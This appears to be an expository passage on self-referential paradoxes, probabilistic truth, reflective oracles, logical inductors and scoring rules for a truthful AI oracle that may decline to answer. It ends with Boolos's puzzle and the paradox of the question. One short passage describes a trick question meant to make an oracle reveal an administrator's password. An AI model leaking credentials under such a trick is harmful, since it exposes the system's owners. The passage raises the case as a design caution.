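No program can compute probabilities that meet the Gaifman condition. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) consider any P that gives probability 1 to the theorems of Peano arithmetic, adds the probabilities of incompatible sentences and satisfies the condition. They prove that P gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. For example, if there is an odd perfect number, Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking that number, so P gives 1 to "There is an odd perfect number." If there is none, Peano arithmetic refutes each candidate, so P gives 0 to the claim that a given finite list contains one, and by the condition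 it gives 0 to the general claim too. The same reasoning extends step by step to sentences with more alternations of "there is" and "for every". By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such a P.

So failing the condition is not always a fault. If there are no odd perfect numbers, the probability that any finite list of numbers contains one should be 0. A mathematician who gives 0.1 to their existence therefore fails the condition, but only because of ordinary uncertainty about an open problem. The failure over G is worse because the oracle is certain.

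Without the condition, Mercier and colleagues can define a probability in arithmetic. They go through a list of all sentences, add each one unless what they already have refutes it, and then average several theories built this way. A program can print a series of guesses that converges to these probabilities, but it can never compute how close they are. They consider this no more useful in practice than an undefinable probability.

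### Revising instead of settling

Kripke's construction settles because it never changes a truth value that it has assigned. The *revision theory of truth*, which Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap set out in a book, has no such restriction. It begins with a guess about which sentences are true, evaluates every sentence classically on that guess, takes the ones that come out true as the next guess, and repeats. Every sentence is true or false at every stage, but it need not stay so. This is how four sentences fare if the first guess is that nothing is true:

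| Sentence | Stages 0 to 5 | Long-run frequency of "true" |
|---|---|---|
| "'0 = 0' is true" | F T T T T T | 1 |
| λ: "λ is not true" | T F T F T F | 1/2 |
| κ: "κ and 'κ is true' are not both true" | T T F T T F | 2/3 |
| τ: "τ is true" | F F F F F F | 0 |

If the first guess had included τ, the truth-teller, its frequency would have been 1.

Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, proposed that a sentence and the claim that it is true should have the same probability. The long-run frequencies have this property because, at each stage, "S is true" has the value S had one stage earlier. The proposal requires the liar sentence λ to have probability 1/2, since P(λ) = 1 − P("λ is true") = 1 − P(λ). Leitgeb showed that the proposal is consistent as long as probabilities only have to be finitely additive.

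*Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2018) constructs a sentence whose frequency of truth never converges. The sentence's value switches only at powers of 3, so each run of one value is twice as long as everything before it, and the frequency keeps moving from 1/3 or less to 2/3 or more and back. A generalized limit can still assign the sentence a number, but there are many such limits and they give different numbers.

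Stopping at the finite stages also makes the Gaifman condition fail badly. In an endless list like Kripke's, which starts with "'0 = 0' is true", only the first thousand items are true at stage 1,000. So "Some item on the list is not true" holds at every finite stage and has frequency 1. But "Some item among the first million is not true" fails from stage one million onwards and has frequency 0. In 2012 Leitgeb applied revision to a probability predicate up to the first infinite stage, where Campbell-Moore found the same kind of failure.

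Campbell-Moore and colleagues therefore continue past the finite stages. At a limit stage, every sentence that has settled on "true" stays true, so the whole list is true from stage ω onwards, as it should be. Frequencies over infinitely many stages are harder to define, so they compute frequencies for finite samples of stages and use an *ultrafilter*, a consistent rule for deciding which collections of samples count as "enough". With a suitable ultrafilter, the liar still gets 1/2, or a value infinitesimally close to 1/2 in a variant that allows infinitesimals. Other values can depend on which ultrafilter a designer picks.

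One method in Campbell-Moore's thesis extends revision to sentences about probability by setting a sentence's probability at each stage to the frequency with which it has been true so far. Suppose π starts with probability 0. It is then true at stage 0, which raises its frequency to 1 and makes it false at stage 1. The frequency falls to 1/2, which is not below 1/2, so π is false again and the frequency falls to 1/3. After that π alternates between true and false, and its frequency approaches 1/2. By the same process, the frequency for the 30% question approaches 0.3, the value the reflection principle requires. The method keeps classical logic and the usual laws of probability, but Campbell-Moore points out that it yields an endless series of interpretations and that singling out one as correct is problematic.

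### Axioms, and what they exclude

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, instead look for basic laws that any such probability should obey. Their system RKf contains standard mathematics, the usual rules for finitely additive probability, including P(not A) = 1 − P(A), and a rule called *necessitation*, which says that if RKf proves S, it also proves P(S) = 1. RKf has no axiom that sentences with probability 1 are true, because that axiom and necessitation together give a contradiction.

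Many principles of self-knowledge that look harmless cannot be added as axioms:

| Added principle | Result |
|---|---|
| If P(S) = 1, then P("P(S) = 1") = 1 | Inconsistent |
| If P(S) < 1, then P("P(S) < 1") = 1 | Inconsistent |
| If P("P(S) < 1") = 1, then P(S) < 1 | Inconsistent |
| If P("P(S) = 1") = 1, then P(S) = 1 | Consistent |
| The probability of S, given that P(S) = a, is a (where defined) | Inconsistent |
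| Everything the system proves has probability 1 | Inconsistent |

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who proposed the fifth as part of a principle about trusting one's future beliefs, had thought it uncontroversial. For the first, let λ now be equivalent to "P(λ) is not 1."

1. Suppose that P(λ) = 1. By the added principle, P("P(λ) = 1") = 1.
2. The system proves that if P(λ) = 1, then λ is false. By necessitation it is certain of this conditional, so P(not λ) = 1 and P(λ) = 0, a contradiction.
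3. So P(λ) is not 1, which is what λ claims. The system has now proved λ, and by necessitation P(λ) = 1, which is another contradiction.

Step 3 applies necessitation to a result that depends on the added principle. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the proof therefore excludes a system that has the principle among its axioms, but not an interpretation in which the principle happens to hold for every sentence.

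Their second system, RKσ, adds the Gaifman condition. It is consistent but *omega-inconsistent*: for some property F, it proves that some number has F and also proves, for each number separately, that the number does not have F. The argument adapts one by Vann McGee. Let δ be equivalent to "At least one of C₁, C₂, C₃, … is false," where C₁ is the claim that P(δ) = 1, C₂ is the claim that P(C₁) = 1, and so on.

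1. Suppose that δ is false. Then all the claims hold. C₁ gives P(δ) = 1, and the later claims give each of C₁, C₂, C₃, … probability 1.
2. Every finite list of the claims then has probability 0 of containing a false one. By the Gaifman condition, the probability that any of them is false is 0. So P(δ) = 0, a contradiction.
3. The system has therefore proved δ. By necessitation it proves C₁, then C₂, then C₃, and so on without end.
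4. But δ is equivalent to the claim that one of them is false.

RKσ does not prove a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can use necessitation only finitely many times, and for each limit on the number of uses there is an interpretation that makes the axioms true. But no interpretation over the ordinary natural numbers makes all the theorems true. An oracle that answered from RKσ would say that one of the claims is false, but would affirm each one when asked about it. Cieśliński and colleagues regard this as "almost as bad as full inconsistency."

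Campbell-Moore's semantics keeps both the ordinary numbers and a version of the Gaifman condition because it gives up necessitation. Its closed-off models make the liar sentence true without giving it probability 1. Cieśliński and colleagues keep necessitation and drop the Gaifman condition. They recommend the theory RKf, and they use revision to obtain an interpretation over the ordinary numbers in which all its theorems are true. But RKf also has an interpretation in which every probability is 0 or 1, so it can't require the liar to have probability 1/2. A designer who adopts RKf therefore still has to choose the probabilities used to score the oracle.

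## Reflective oracles and logical inductors

The theory of Christiano and his co-authors gives the liar question about output an internal probability of 1/2, but that number would describe the oracle's behaviour only if the oracle chose its answer at random. Researchers at and around MIRI have since developed two constructions for questions about what programs do. A reflective oracle gives some of its answers at random, while a logical inductor is an ordinary program that computes approximate probabilities and improves them day by day.

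### A device that answers questions about programs that use it

In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that a program can consult in a single step, usually about something no program can compute. A *reflective oracle* is an oracle in this older sense, not an AI system. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced it in *Reflective Oracles* to solve a problem in game theory.

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing time, and each has the other's source code. If each could predict the other, the first would copy the second's choice and the second would choose the opposite of the first's, so no pair of choices would satisfy both. If each simulates the other, neither finishes. A black box that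 decides which ordinary programs halt doesn't help, because it cannot in general predict programs that consult it.

A reflective oracle can make such predictions, within limits. The programs it deals with may flip coins and may consult the reflective oracle itself. A query consists of a program M and a rational number p between 0 and 1, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. For programs that are certain to stop with output 0 or 1, the requirements are:

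- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is always "above".
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the answer is always "below".
- If the probability is exactly p, either answer is allowed, and the reflective oracle may choose between them at random.

A reflective oracle draws each answer independently at random, even if a program repeats the same query. The probability of "above" for every query therefore describes the oracle completely.

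### The contrary machine

Let M be a program that asks the reflective oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "above" and 1 if the answer is "below". (A program can contain a description of its own code, by much the same trick as the diagonal lemma.) Let x be the probability that the oracle answers "above". M then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

1. Suppose that 1 − x is above 1/2. The answer must then always be "above", so x is 1 and M never outputs 1, a contradiction.
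2. Suppose that 1 − x is below 1/2. The answer must then always be "below", so x is 0 and M always outputs 1, another contradiction.
3. So 1 − x is exactly 1/2, and the reflective oracle answers by flipping a fair coin.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) stress in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle must treat this program the same way. If M asks about the threshold 0.3 instead, the same steps show that M must output 1 exactly 30% of the time. M outputs 1 only when the answer is "below", so the oracle must answer "above" 70% of the time. The reflection principle also gave 0.3 for the 30% question, but as a degree of belief rather than a frequency that one could measure by running M many times, as it is here.

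M gains nothing by asking more than once. If it asks three times and does the opposite of the majority, the reflective oracle only has to adjust its frequency:

| Program | How often the answer is "above" | How often the program outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about itself at 1/2, does the opposite | 50% | 50% |
| Asks about itself at 0.3, does the opposite | 70% | 30% |
| Asks three times at 0.3, does the opposite of the majority | About 64% | 30% |
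| Asks about itself at 1/2, does what the answer predicts | 0%, 50% or 100% | The same |

The program in the last row is a truth-teller. If the oracle always answers "above", the program always outputs 1, which makes the answer correct, and "below" works just as well. Each of the three values occurs in some reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can fix the answers to any set of queries in advance and still find answers to all the others that meet the requirements. A designer can therefore fix the truth-teller's answer at any of the three values, and because the program consults the oracle only about itself, the fixed answer also meets the requirements. Reflective oracles are thus as underdetermined on truth-tellers as the distributions of Christiano and his co-authors.

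### What randomizing gives up

To stay consistent, the reflective oracle has no determinate answer when M outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues read "above" as "at least 1/2" and "below" as "at most 1/2", so both answers are true in this case. On a strict reading, "above 1/2" is false, and the oracle gives this false answer half the time.

The difference matters if someone puts the contrary machine's query to an AI oracle in English: "Is there a more than even chance that you will answer 'no' to this question?" If the chance of "no" is more than even, the true answer is "yes", and the oracle is wrong whenever it says "no". If the chance is even or less, the true answer is "no", and the oracle is wrong whenever it says "yes". The oracle is therefore wrong at least half the time on the strict reading, however it randomizes. If the designer accepts either answer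 when the chance is exactly even, an oracle that flips a fair coin is always right.

Letting the oracle choose its answer by coin flip doesn't resolve the original liar question about output, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" The question is about the single word the oracle prints, not the probability of printing it, and whichever word the coin selects is a false answer.

Randomizing helps more with the question "Will the number you print in reply to this question be below 0.3?" An oracle that always prints the same number is off by at least 0.3. Suppose instead that it prints 0.29 with probability 0.3 and 0.30 otherwise. Beforehand, the chance of a number below 0.3 is 0.3, and both possible answers are within 0.01 of that chance. But an auditor who compares the printed number with what happened will still find an error of 0.71 if the oracle printed 0.29, or 0.3 if it printed 0.30.

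### Finding a reflective oracle

The argument about M concerns one program, but programs can consult the reflective oracle about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle handles all programs at once. They consider pairs of tables, one listing a probability of "above" for every query and the other listing a probability of output 1 for every program in every state. Each pair determines which pairs may come next. The three requirements give the new probabilities of "above", and running each program for one step gives the new probabilities of output 1. Kakutani's theorem then yields a pair that can follow itself. As in the existence proof for the reflection principle, the argument needs the freedom at equality.

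Finite cases have a simpler proof that also shows how to calculate the oracle's probabilities. The proof, by Fallenstein and colleagues, covers a finite set of queries about programs that consult the reflective oracle only on queries in that set, and at most a fixed number of times. It turns the set into a game with one main player for each query. The player for the query about M at threshold p can take a sure payoff of p or a payoff equal to the chance that M outputs 1. The second option is better exactly when the answer must be "above", and the player is indifferent exactly when either answer is allowed. Additional players copy the main players' choices to represent repeated consultations. In a *Nash equilibrium* no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and any equilibrium of this game gives suitable probabilities for the set. A designer could therefore use standard software to find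 the right frequencies for a day's worth of questions about programs that refer only to each other.

No program can calculate, for every query, how often a reflective oracle answers "above", even to within 1/3. The following proof adapts an argument from Leike and colleagues. Suppose such a program existed. Let N be a program that uses it, without consulting the oracle, to predict the answer to the query about N itself at threshold 1/2, and then does the opposite. N uses no randomness, so its output is certain, and the probability of "above" must be 0 or 1. An estimate to within 1/3 is enough to tell 0 from 1, so N always falsifies the oracle's answer, which is a contradiction. M cannot do this, because it receives only a random answer and not the probability of that answer.

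A program can, however, approach a reflective oracle in the limit. Leike and colleagues describe a search that proceeds by levels. At level k, it assigns probabilities to the first k queries, in multiples of 1/2ᵏ, and runs the programs for k steps to check whether any answer is already wrong. If no acceptable assignment refines the one from the previous level, the search goes back and tries another at that level. Each level has only finitely many assignments, so the search eventually settles on one assignment at each level, and these converge to a reflective oracle. Nobody can tell from the search itself when a given value has settled.

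The definition must change for programs that may run forever. The oracle must now answer "above" if M outputs 1 with probability above p, and "below" if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. If M never stops, neither condition applies, so the oracle may answer "above" even for p = 0.99, although M never outputs 1. This freedom and the randomness leave too little information in the answers for any program to use them to decide which programs halt, as Leike and colleagues prove.

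### Predictors inside the world they predict

Later work mostly uses reflective oracles to model agents that predict each other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes a reflective oracle as a way to select one fixed point that all the players know. Sharing a fixed point matters for truth-tellers. Suppose that two AI oracles are each asked, "Will the other oracle answer 'yes' to its question?" Both are right if they give the same answer, and both are wrong if their answers differ. Two oracles that consult the same reflective oracle will rely on the same fixed point, but one of the available fixed points is for each to flip a coin, so their answers could still differ.

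Wyeth and colleagues also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go further, with agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they are learning about and predict their own actions together with their observations. In one example, two identical copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents weigh only the causal effects of an action, so they reach a Nash equilibrium in which both defect. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice can cooperate. Predictions are consistent in both cases. A reflective oracle can ensure that an agent predicts itself correctly, but its behaviour still depends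 on how it uses the predictions.

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses a stricter definition, taken from Wyeth and colleagues, that rules out inconsistent answers about the same program. For a program that never stops, the original definition lets the oracle answer "above" at the threshold 0.9 and "below" at 0.2. The stricter definition gives each program a single crossover value. The oracle always answers "above" for thresholds under that value and "below" for thresholds over it, and may answer randomly only at the value itself. For a program that never stops, the crossover value is still arbitrary.

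Kusum applies this to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that averages the forecasts of a class of hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. In the usual version, this average is harder to compute than the forecasts of a computable hypothesis. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to its own class, and Kusum proves that the class also contains every hypothesis that can be computed from the predictor's forecasts. A hypothesis can therefore refer to the predictor evaluating it.

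This kind of self-reference is useful. In some bit sequences, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The ordinary Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn the repetition. Kusum compares the reflective predictor with a hypothesis that gives each even bit's correct value probability 1 and uses the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits. The predictor's total loss, measured by the logarithms of its probabilities, can exceed the hypothesis's by at most a fixed amount that depends on the length of the hypothesis's description. Their losses on the odd bits are equal, so the predictor's total loss on the even bits is at most that same amount, and it must learn the repetition.

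### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

A reflective oracle is a black box that no program can replace, but an ordinary program can carry out *logical induction*. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a market in which people trade shares in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.7. Each day the program publishes new prices, while a separate, slower process publishes theorems as it proves them.

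Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, and once the theorem appeared, every further share would earn a profit of 50 cents. In general, a trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. To measure gains and losses, one values the trader's shares in every way logically compatible with the theorems published so far. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it, where a trader is efficient if it can work out its orders for day n in time polynomial in n.

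Traders' orders must also change continuously with prices, which matters for self-reference. For a sentence that is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents, a trader without this restriction could buy at any price below 50 cents and sell at any price from 50 cents up, so no price would balance the market. But a continuous trader who buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents must do neither at some price in between.

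Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute a logical inductor. Each day, the program combines a growing number of possible traders into a single trading firm, giving each trader a budget to limit its losses. It then looks for prices at which the firm could gain at most a tiny amount from that day's orders, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices at which the firm could gain nothing. The program can compute suitable prices because they only need to be close to these, so it can try one list of fractions after another until one works.

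### Sentences about their own current price

For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "The price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents." Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 80 cents as n grows. The same holds for any other threshold strictly between $0 and $1. If the price stayed well below 80 cents, the sentences would be true, and traders could keep making money by buying shares. If it stayed well above, the sentences would be false, and traders could keep making money by selling shares.

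It is not enough for the price to be close to 80 cents. If it were always slightly below, every χₙ would be true, and a trader who bought a share each day would gain about 20 cents each time. If it were always slightly above, a trader could sell worthless shares for about 80 cents each. A simple pattern would fail too. If the price were slightly above 80 cents on every fifth day and slightly below on the others, a trader could profit by buying or selling according to the date.

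The later digits of the price must therefore look random to every efficient trader, with about an 80% chance of being on the low side. A share bought for 80 cents pays $1 about 80% of the time, so the trader breaks even on average. The precise theorem is slightly weaker, since it guarantees only that the fraction of true sentences among the first n keeps returning arbitrarily close to 0.8. Garrabrant and colleagues do not claim here that the fraction converges to 0.8.

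Unlike a reflective oracle's coin flips, these digits only look random. An ordinary program computes them, so anyone with enough computing time can find out whether χₙ is true. Each day's price differs from the sentence's actual value by about 20 cents if the sentence is true and about 80 cents if it is false, and the calibration appears only over many days.

Logical inductors also learn to price statements about their own prices accurately. Consider the statement that a sentence's price lies in a given interval. If the price is inside the interval and not too close to either end, the statement has a price near $1 on the same day. If the price is clearly outside, the statement has a price near $0. For a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can list, the margins and the errors both shrink to zero. The reflection principle could keep only one direction of the corresponding equivalence,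 but logical inductors keep both because neither has to hold exactly.

The results about future prices show the same tolerance. Some sentences state that their own price on a later day will be below 50 cents. The probability of such a sentence, on the assumption that its later price will be exactly 50 cents, tends to 0, as it should, because the assumption makes the sentence false. If the assumption is only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, the probability is about 1/2.

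These guarantees concern the long run, so they give no assurance about the answer to a paradoxical question that an operator asks once, on the first day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how soon it becomes accurate.

### Questions about truth

Both constructions are about computations, but many questions about truth are not. A program can search for an odd perfect number and output 1 if it finds one. If such a number exists, a reflective oracle must answer "above" when asked whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If none exists, the program runs forever and the oracle may give either answer. An answer of "above" is no evidence that the number exists, but a truth objective should reward only the true answer.

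A query has to name a program, so "Is 'no' the true answer to this question?" can't be put as one. A designer could replace "true" with "marked correct by the scoring program" and let that program consult a reflective oracle. The scoring program then has to mark "no" correct exactly when it doesn't, which makes it the contrary machine, and it marks "no" correct half the time. This is a workable way to assign scores, and being marked correct may be all that some users mean by "the true answer". But it restores the T-schema only for probabilities. Whenever the scoring program marks "no" correct, the answer to the reworded question is "yes", so "no" is wrong.

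Logical inductors can price any sentence in their language, including sentences about infinitely many numbers, but a sentence's price does not determine whether it is true. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, although the statement is true. The price of that statement settles strictly between $0 and $1, like the price of any other sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. However, a logical inductor does learn to expect no contradiction within any proof length that a program can compute.

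One can also add a truth predicate to the language, with axioms such as the Kripke-Feferman system KF. KF alone leaves the liar sentence undecided, so the sentence's price settles strictly between $0 and $1. KF also has two strengthened versions, and the price tends to $1 under the one that proves the liar sentence and to $0 under the one that refutes it. A designer who scored an oracle by these prices would therefore have settled the liar's value by choosing the axioms.

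## Whether declining to answer saves the objective

The liar question about output, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", has survived every theory so far, because whichever word the oracle prints misstates what it does. But the oracle has so far had to print one of the two. Suppose that it may also decline, and that the designer scores its responses as follows:

- A true answer scores 1.
- Declining scores 0.
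- A false answer scores −1.

Both answers to the liar question about output are false, so each scores −1, and picking one at random also scores −1. Declining scores 0, so it is the best response.

The rule gives the oracle no reason to decline ordinary questions. Take a question whose answer doesn't depend on the reply, such as one about tomorrow's weather, and let p be the oracle's probability for "yes". The expected score of "yes" is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and the expected score of "no" is 1 − 2p. At least one of these is 0 or more, so declining never has a higher expected score than the likelier answer. A designer who wants the oracle to stay silent when unsure can raise the penalty. If a false answer scores −3, answering has a higher expected score than silence only when the oracle is more than 75% sure. Silence could then mean either that the oracle is unsure or that any answer it gave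 would be false.

### A true answer that the oracle cannot give

If an oracle declines to answer the liar question about output, it has not answered "no", so "no" was the true answer. A designer might dismiss this because the question assumes that the oracle will answer. The question "Will you respond with anything other than 'yes'?" does not assume this. Declining counts as a response other than "yes", so an oracle that declines makes "yes" the true answer.

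| Response | Is it something other than "yes"? | True answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | No | "No" | −1 |
| "No" | Yes | "Yes" | −1 |
| Declining | Yes | "Yes" | 0 |

Declining is again the best response. The question then has a true answer, "yes", which anyone can give except the oracle in the reply that the question is about. A second oracle can say "yes" and score 1. So can the same oracle a moment later, if a user asks, "Did you respond to my last question with anything other than 'yes'?"

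An oracle can therefore avoid stating falsehoods if it declines whenever it isn't certain that its answer would be true once given. But no oracle can answer every question that has a true answer. Adding responses such as "maybe" or "void" doesn't change this, since these are also responses other than "yes".

An oracle that writes free text might try "Indeed", which means "yes" without being that word. The question then needs to be about meaning, such as "Will you do anything other than answer this question in the affirmative?" Rabern and Rabern make the same adjustment for gods who reply "ja" or "da", replacing a question about the word "ja" with one about "the word that means no in your language". The oracle could still write "I am declining to answer", which is true and lets the user infer that the correct answer is yes. But if a grader counted that sentence as an affirmative answer, the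 answer would be false.

A questioner can also make the truth of an answer depend on a favour. The logician Raymond Smullyan imagined asking someone who has agreed to answer truthfully, "Will you either answer no to this question or pay me two million dollars?" "No" would be false, because saying it makes the first half true. "Yes" is true only if the person pays. Suppose a user asks an oracle, "Will you either answer 'no' to this question or include the administrator's password in your reply?" Declining scores 0, while "Yes, and the password is …" scores 1. The scoring rule rewards the leak as long as true answers score more than declining, so the designer needs a separate penalty for leaking.

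### A question about the score

The rule runs into a different problem with the question "Will your response here score below 1?"

- Declining scores 0 by definition.
- If "no" scores 1, it doesn't score below 1, so it is true and should score 1. If "no" scores −1, it does score below 1, so it is false and should score −1. Either score is consistent.
- If "yes" scores 1, it doesn't score below 1, so it is false and should score −1. If it scores −1, it is true and should score 1. Neither score is consistent.

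The rule is therefore undefined for "yes" and underdetermined for "no". The oracle can still decline and score 0, but nobody can say whether declining is its best response, because neither "yes" nor "no" has a settled score.

A designer could add a clause that gives 0 to any answer without a consistent score. "Yes" would then score 0, which is below 1, so it would be a true answer that the rule doesn't reward. This is the strengthened liar again, with "scores below 1" in place of "is not true".

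Rabern and Rabern put a closely related question to Random, a god in Boolos's puzzle who flips a coin in his head and speaks truly on heads and falsely on tails. They ask him, "Are you going to answer this question with a lie?" On heads he is not going to lie, so he truthfully says "no". On tails he is going to lie, so the true answer is "yes" and he says "no". He therefore always says "no", and the coin determines whether that answer is true.

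The designer can remove the undefined score by asking about something that happens in the world: "Will the grader print a number below 1 for your response here?" Suppose the oracle says "yes". If the grader prints −1, "yes" was true and the grader should have printed 1. If it prints 1, "yes" was false and it should have printed −1. If it prints nothing, "yes" was also false and it should again have printed −1. The objective now has a definite score for every response, but no grader can print the right one for "yes". The question has become a liar question about the grader's output, and letting the grader decline doesn't help, just as letting the oracle decline didn't help with "Will you respond with anything other than 'yes'?"

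### Gods who cannot answer

Philosophers have worked out how an asker can use such refusals, mostly while trying to solve Boolos's puzzle in fewer than the three questions it allows. The solver must find out which god is True, which is False and which is Random, and can put each question to only one god.

The gods can stand in six possible orders. If each question has only two possible replies, two questions can distinguish at most four cases, so the solver needs all three. If a god can also fail to answer, each question has three possible outcomes, and two questions can distinguish up to nine cases.

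Rabern and Rabern's question about Zephyr, Eurus and Aeolus has all three outcomes. The first god has to say whether (a) he will answer "no" and the second god is Zephyr, or (b) the second god is Eurus. Checking each reply shows why the outcomes differ:

| The second god is | If the first god says "yes" | If he says "no" | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus | True, because (b) holds | False, because (b) holds | Says "yes" |
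| Aeolus | False, because (a) and (b) both fail | True, because (a) and (b) both fail | Says "no" |
| Zephyr | False, because (a) requires him to say "no" | False, because saying "no" makes (a) hold | Neither |

To apply this to Boolos's gods, Rabern and Rabern put each question q inside another: "If I asked you q in your current mental state, would you say 'ja'?" A truthful god replies "ja" exactly when the answer to q is yes, whether "ja" means yes or no. So does a lying god, because he lies about the lie he would have told. Boolos's version of Random is always either truthful or lying when he answers, so the method works on him too. The solver identifies the second god with one question, then asks that god about one of the other two.

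Rabern and Rabern thought that this made the puzzle too easy, and proposed a harder one in which Random picks "ja" or "da" by coin flip. In 2010 the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano solved it in two questions. Wheeler and Barahona explain that his solution uses the fact that True and False each have questions they can't answer, while Random always answers. A god who stays silent is therefore not Random.

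A god can also be silent because he doesn't know the answer, even when the question isn't self-referential. Wheeler and Barahona ask god A whether he and B would agree about Lisbon being south of Oxford. If A is True or False and B is Random, A can't predict B's reply, so he can't be sure of either telling the truth or lying. His silence reveals something about who the gods are, although the question mentions only two cities, so a vow never to discuss each other's identities might not keep them secret.

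Uzquiano removed the asymmetry in a puzzle of his own by giving Random a three-sided die, so that he says "da", says "ja" or stays silent with equal probability. Wheeler and Barahona prove that two questions are then no longer enough:

1. Whichever god the solver asks first may be Random, who can respond in any of the three ways. The two orders in which he is Random therefore remain possible after every response.
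2. The other four orders have to be divided among three responses, so at least one response leaves two of them.
3. After that response four orders remain, and a single question with three outcomes can't separate four.

Colomina-Almiñana and Stinga (2018), in *Boolos' Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever in its purest form*, stress that Boolos asks for yes-or-no questions and hold that his gods must always answer rather than stay silent. That may be the right reading of Boolos, but it doesn't help an oracle, because an oracle can't fulfil a duty to answer truly when asked the liar question about its output.

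*All Solutions to the Hardest Logic Puzzle Ever*, a draft paper, instead restricts the solver to questions that have a correct answer for every god in every circumstance. An oracle's designers could adopt this test. Its advantage over the filters on wording is that it covers all possible facts, so nobody needs to know the actual ones to apply it. But it is strict enough to exclude "Is the last answer in today's log 'no'?", which is paradoxical on days when nobody asks anything afterwards. The oracle would have to refuse that question on every other day as well.

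### The paradox of the question

In *The Paradox of the Question* (Markosian 1997), an angel appears at a philosophy conference and offers a truthful answer to one question. Unlike Boolos's solver, who knows what he wants to find out, the philosophers don't know what would be best to ask, so they ask for an ordered pair: the best question they could ask, and its answer. The angel replies that the pair consists of the question they have just asked and the answer he is now giving, and then disappears. Markosian leaves the reader to work out what went wrong.

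*On the Paradox of the Question* (Sider 1997) argues that the angel's answer was false. If it were true, the philosophers' question would be the best one, but its answer would be useless, and a question with a useless answer is not the best one. Sider finds a harder problem in a variant that asks for *one* of the best questions and one of its answers. If this variant is itself one of the best questions, the angel may truthfully return it paired with its own useless answer. "What is the solution to world hunger?" seems not to carry that risk, so the variant is not among the best. But if it isn't among the best, the risk disappears. Its answer then includes the answer to one of the best questions, which makes it just as good as that question. Sider says he can't resolve this.

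Wasserman and Whitcomb (2011), in *The Paradox of the Question*, deny that there has to be a best question. If there is none, the angel should have said, "I'm sorry, there is no such ordered pair", a reply they call a corrective. An oracle could use correctives too, but unlike silence, a corrective makes a claim and can be false. "That question has no true answer" would be a false response to "Will you respond with anything other than 'yes'?", because giving that response makes "yes" the true answer. Here the oracle does better to decline without giving that reason.

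As Wasserman and Whitcomb report, Scott and Scott proposed in 1999 to number all the questions in English and ask the angel for the whole sequence of answers, with the word "rhubarb" wherever a number doesn't code an answerable question. This scheme allows a third response, but it fails on the familiar question "Does your sequence give anything other than 'yes' for this question?" The right entry is "no" if the sequence gives "yes", and "yes" if it gives "no" or "rhubarb". No sequence fits the description, so an honest angel would need a corrective.

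Varzi (2001), in *The Best Question*, asks an angel for a list of question-answer pairs with the most beneficial first, and limits every question and answer to a fixed number of words from a fixed vocabulary. He points out that the angel's full reply is longer than the limit, so the list can't contain it. But the limit still allows short questions about the list. "Does your list fail to pair this question with 'yes'?" has only ten words and causes the same problem as before.

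Even where a true answer exists, the angel may give a useless one, because he has promised only to be truthful. Wasserman and Whitcomb note that he could say that the solution to world hunger is the solution to world hunger. A truth objective would give this reply 1 point, more than it gives an honest refusal. Varzi relies on the angel to be cooperative, while Wasserman and Whitcomb look for a question that forces him to be. They ask for something such that telling them about it would benefit them as much as anything he could say. An honest angel can't give an empty reply, because it wouldn't benefit them and so would be false. As with the liar question about output, the truth of the answer depends on the effect of giving it, but here this helps the asker. Wasserman and Whitcomb admit that if for everything the angel could say there were something still more beneficial, he would have to reply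 that nothing fits their request.

### What an asker learns from a refusal

*The NP genie*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, describes a genie that answers only by pointing, in at most 1,000 characters, to evidence that any competent person can check. If the genie produces nothing, the asker learns that no such evidence exists. One commenter, Ernest Davis, suggests asking for the smallest counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics. An answer would refute the conjecture. If the genie produced nothing, the asker would learn that any counterexample is greater than about 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

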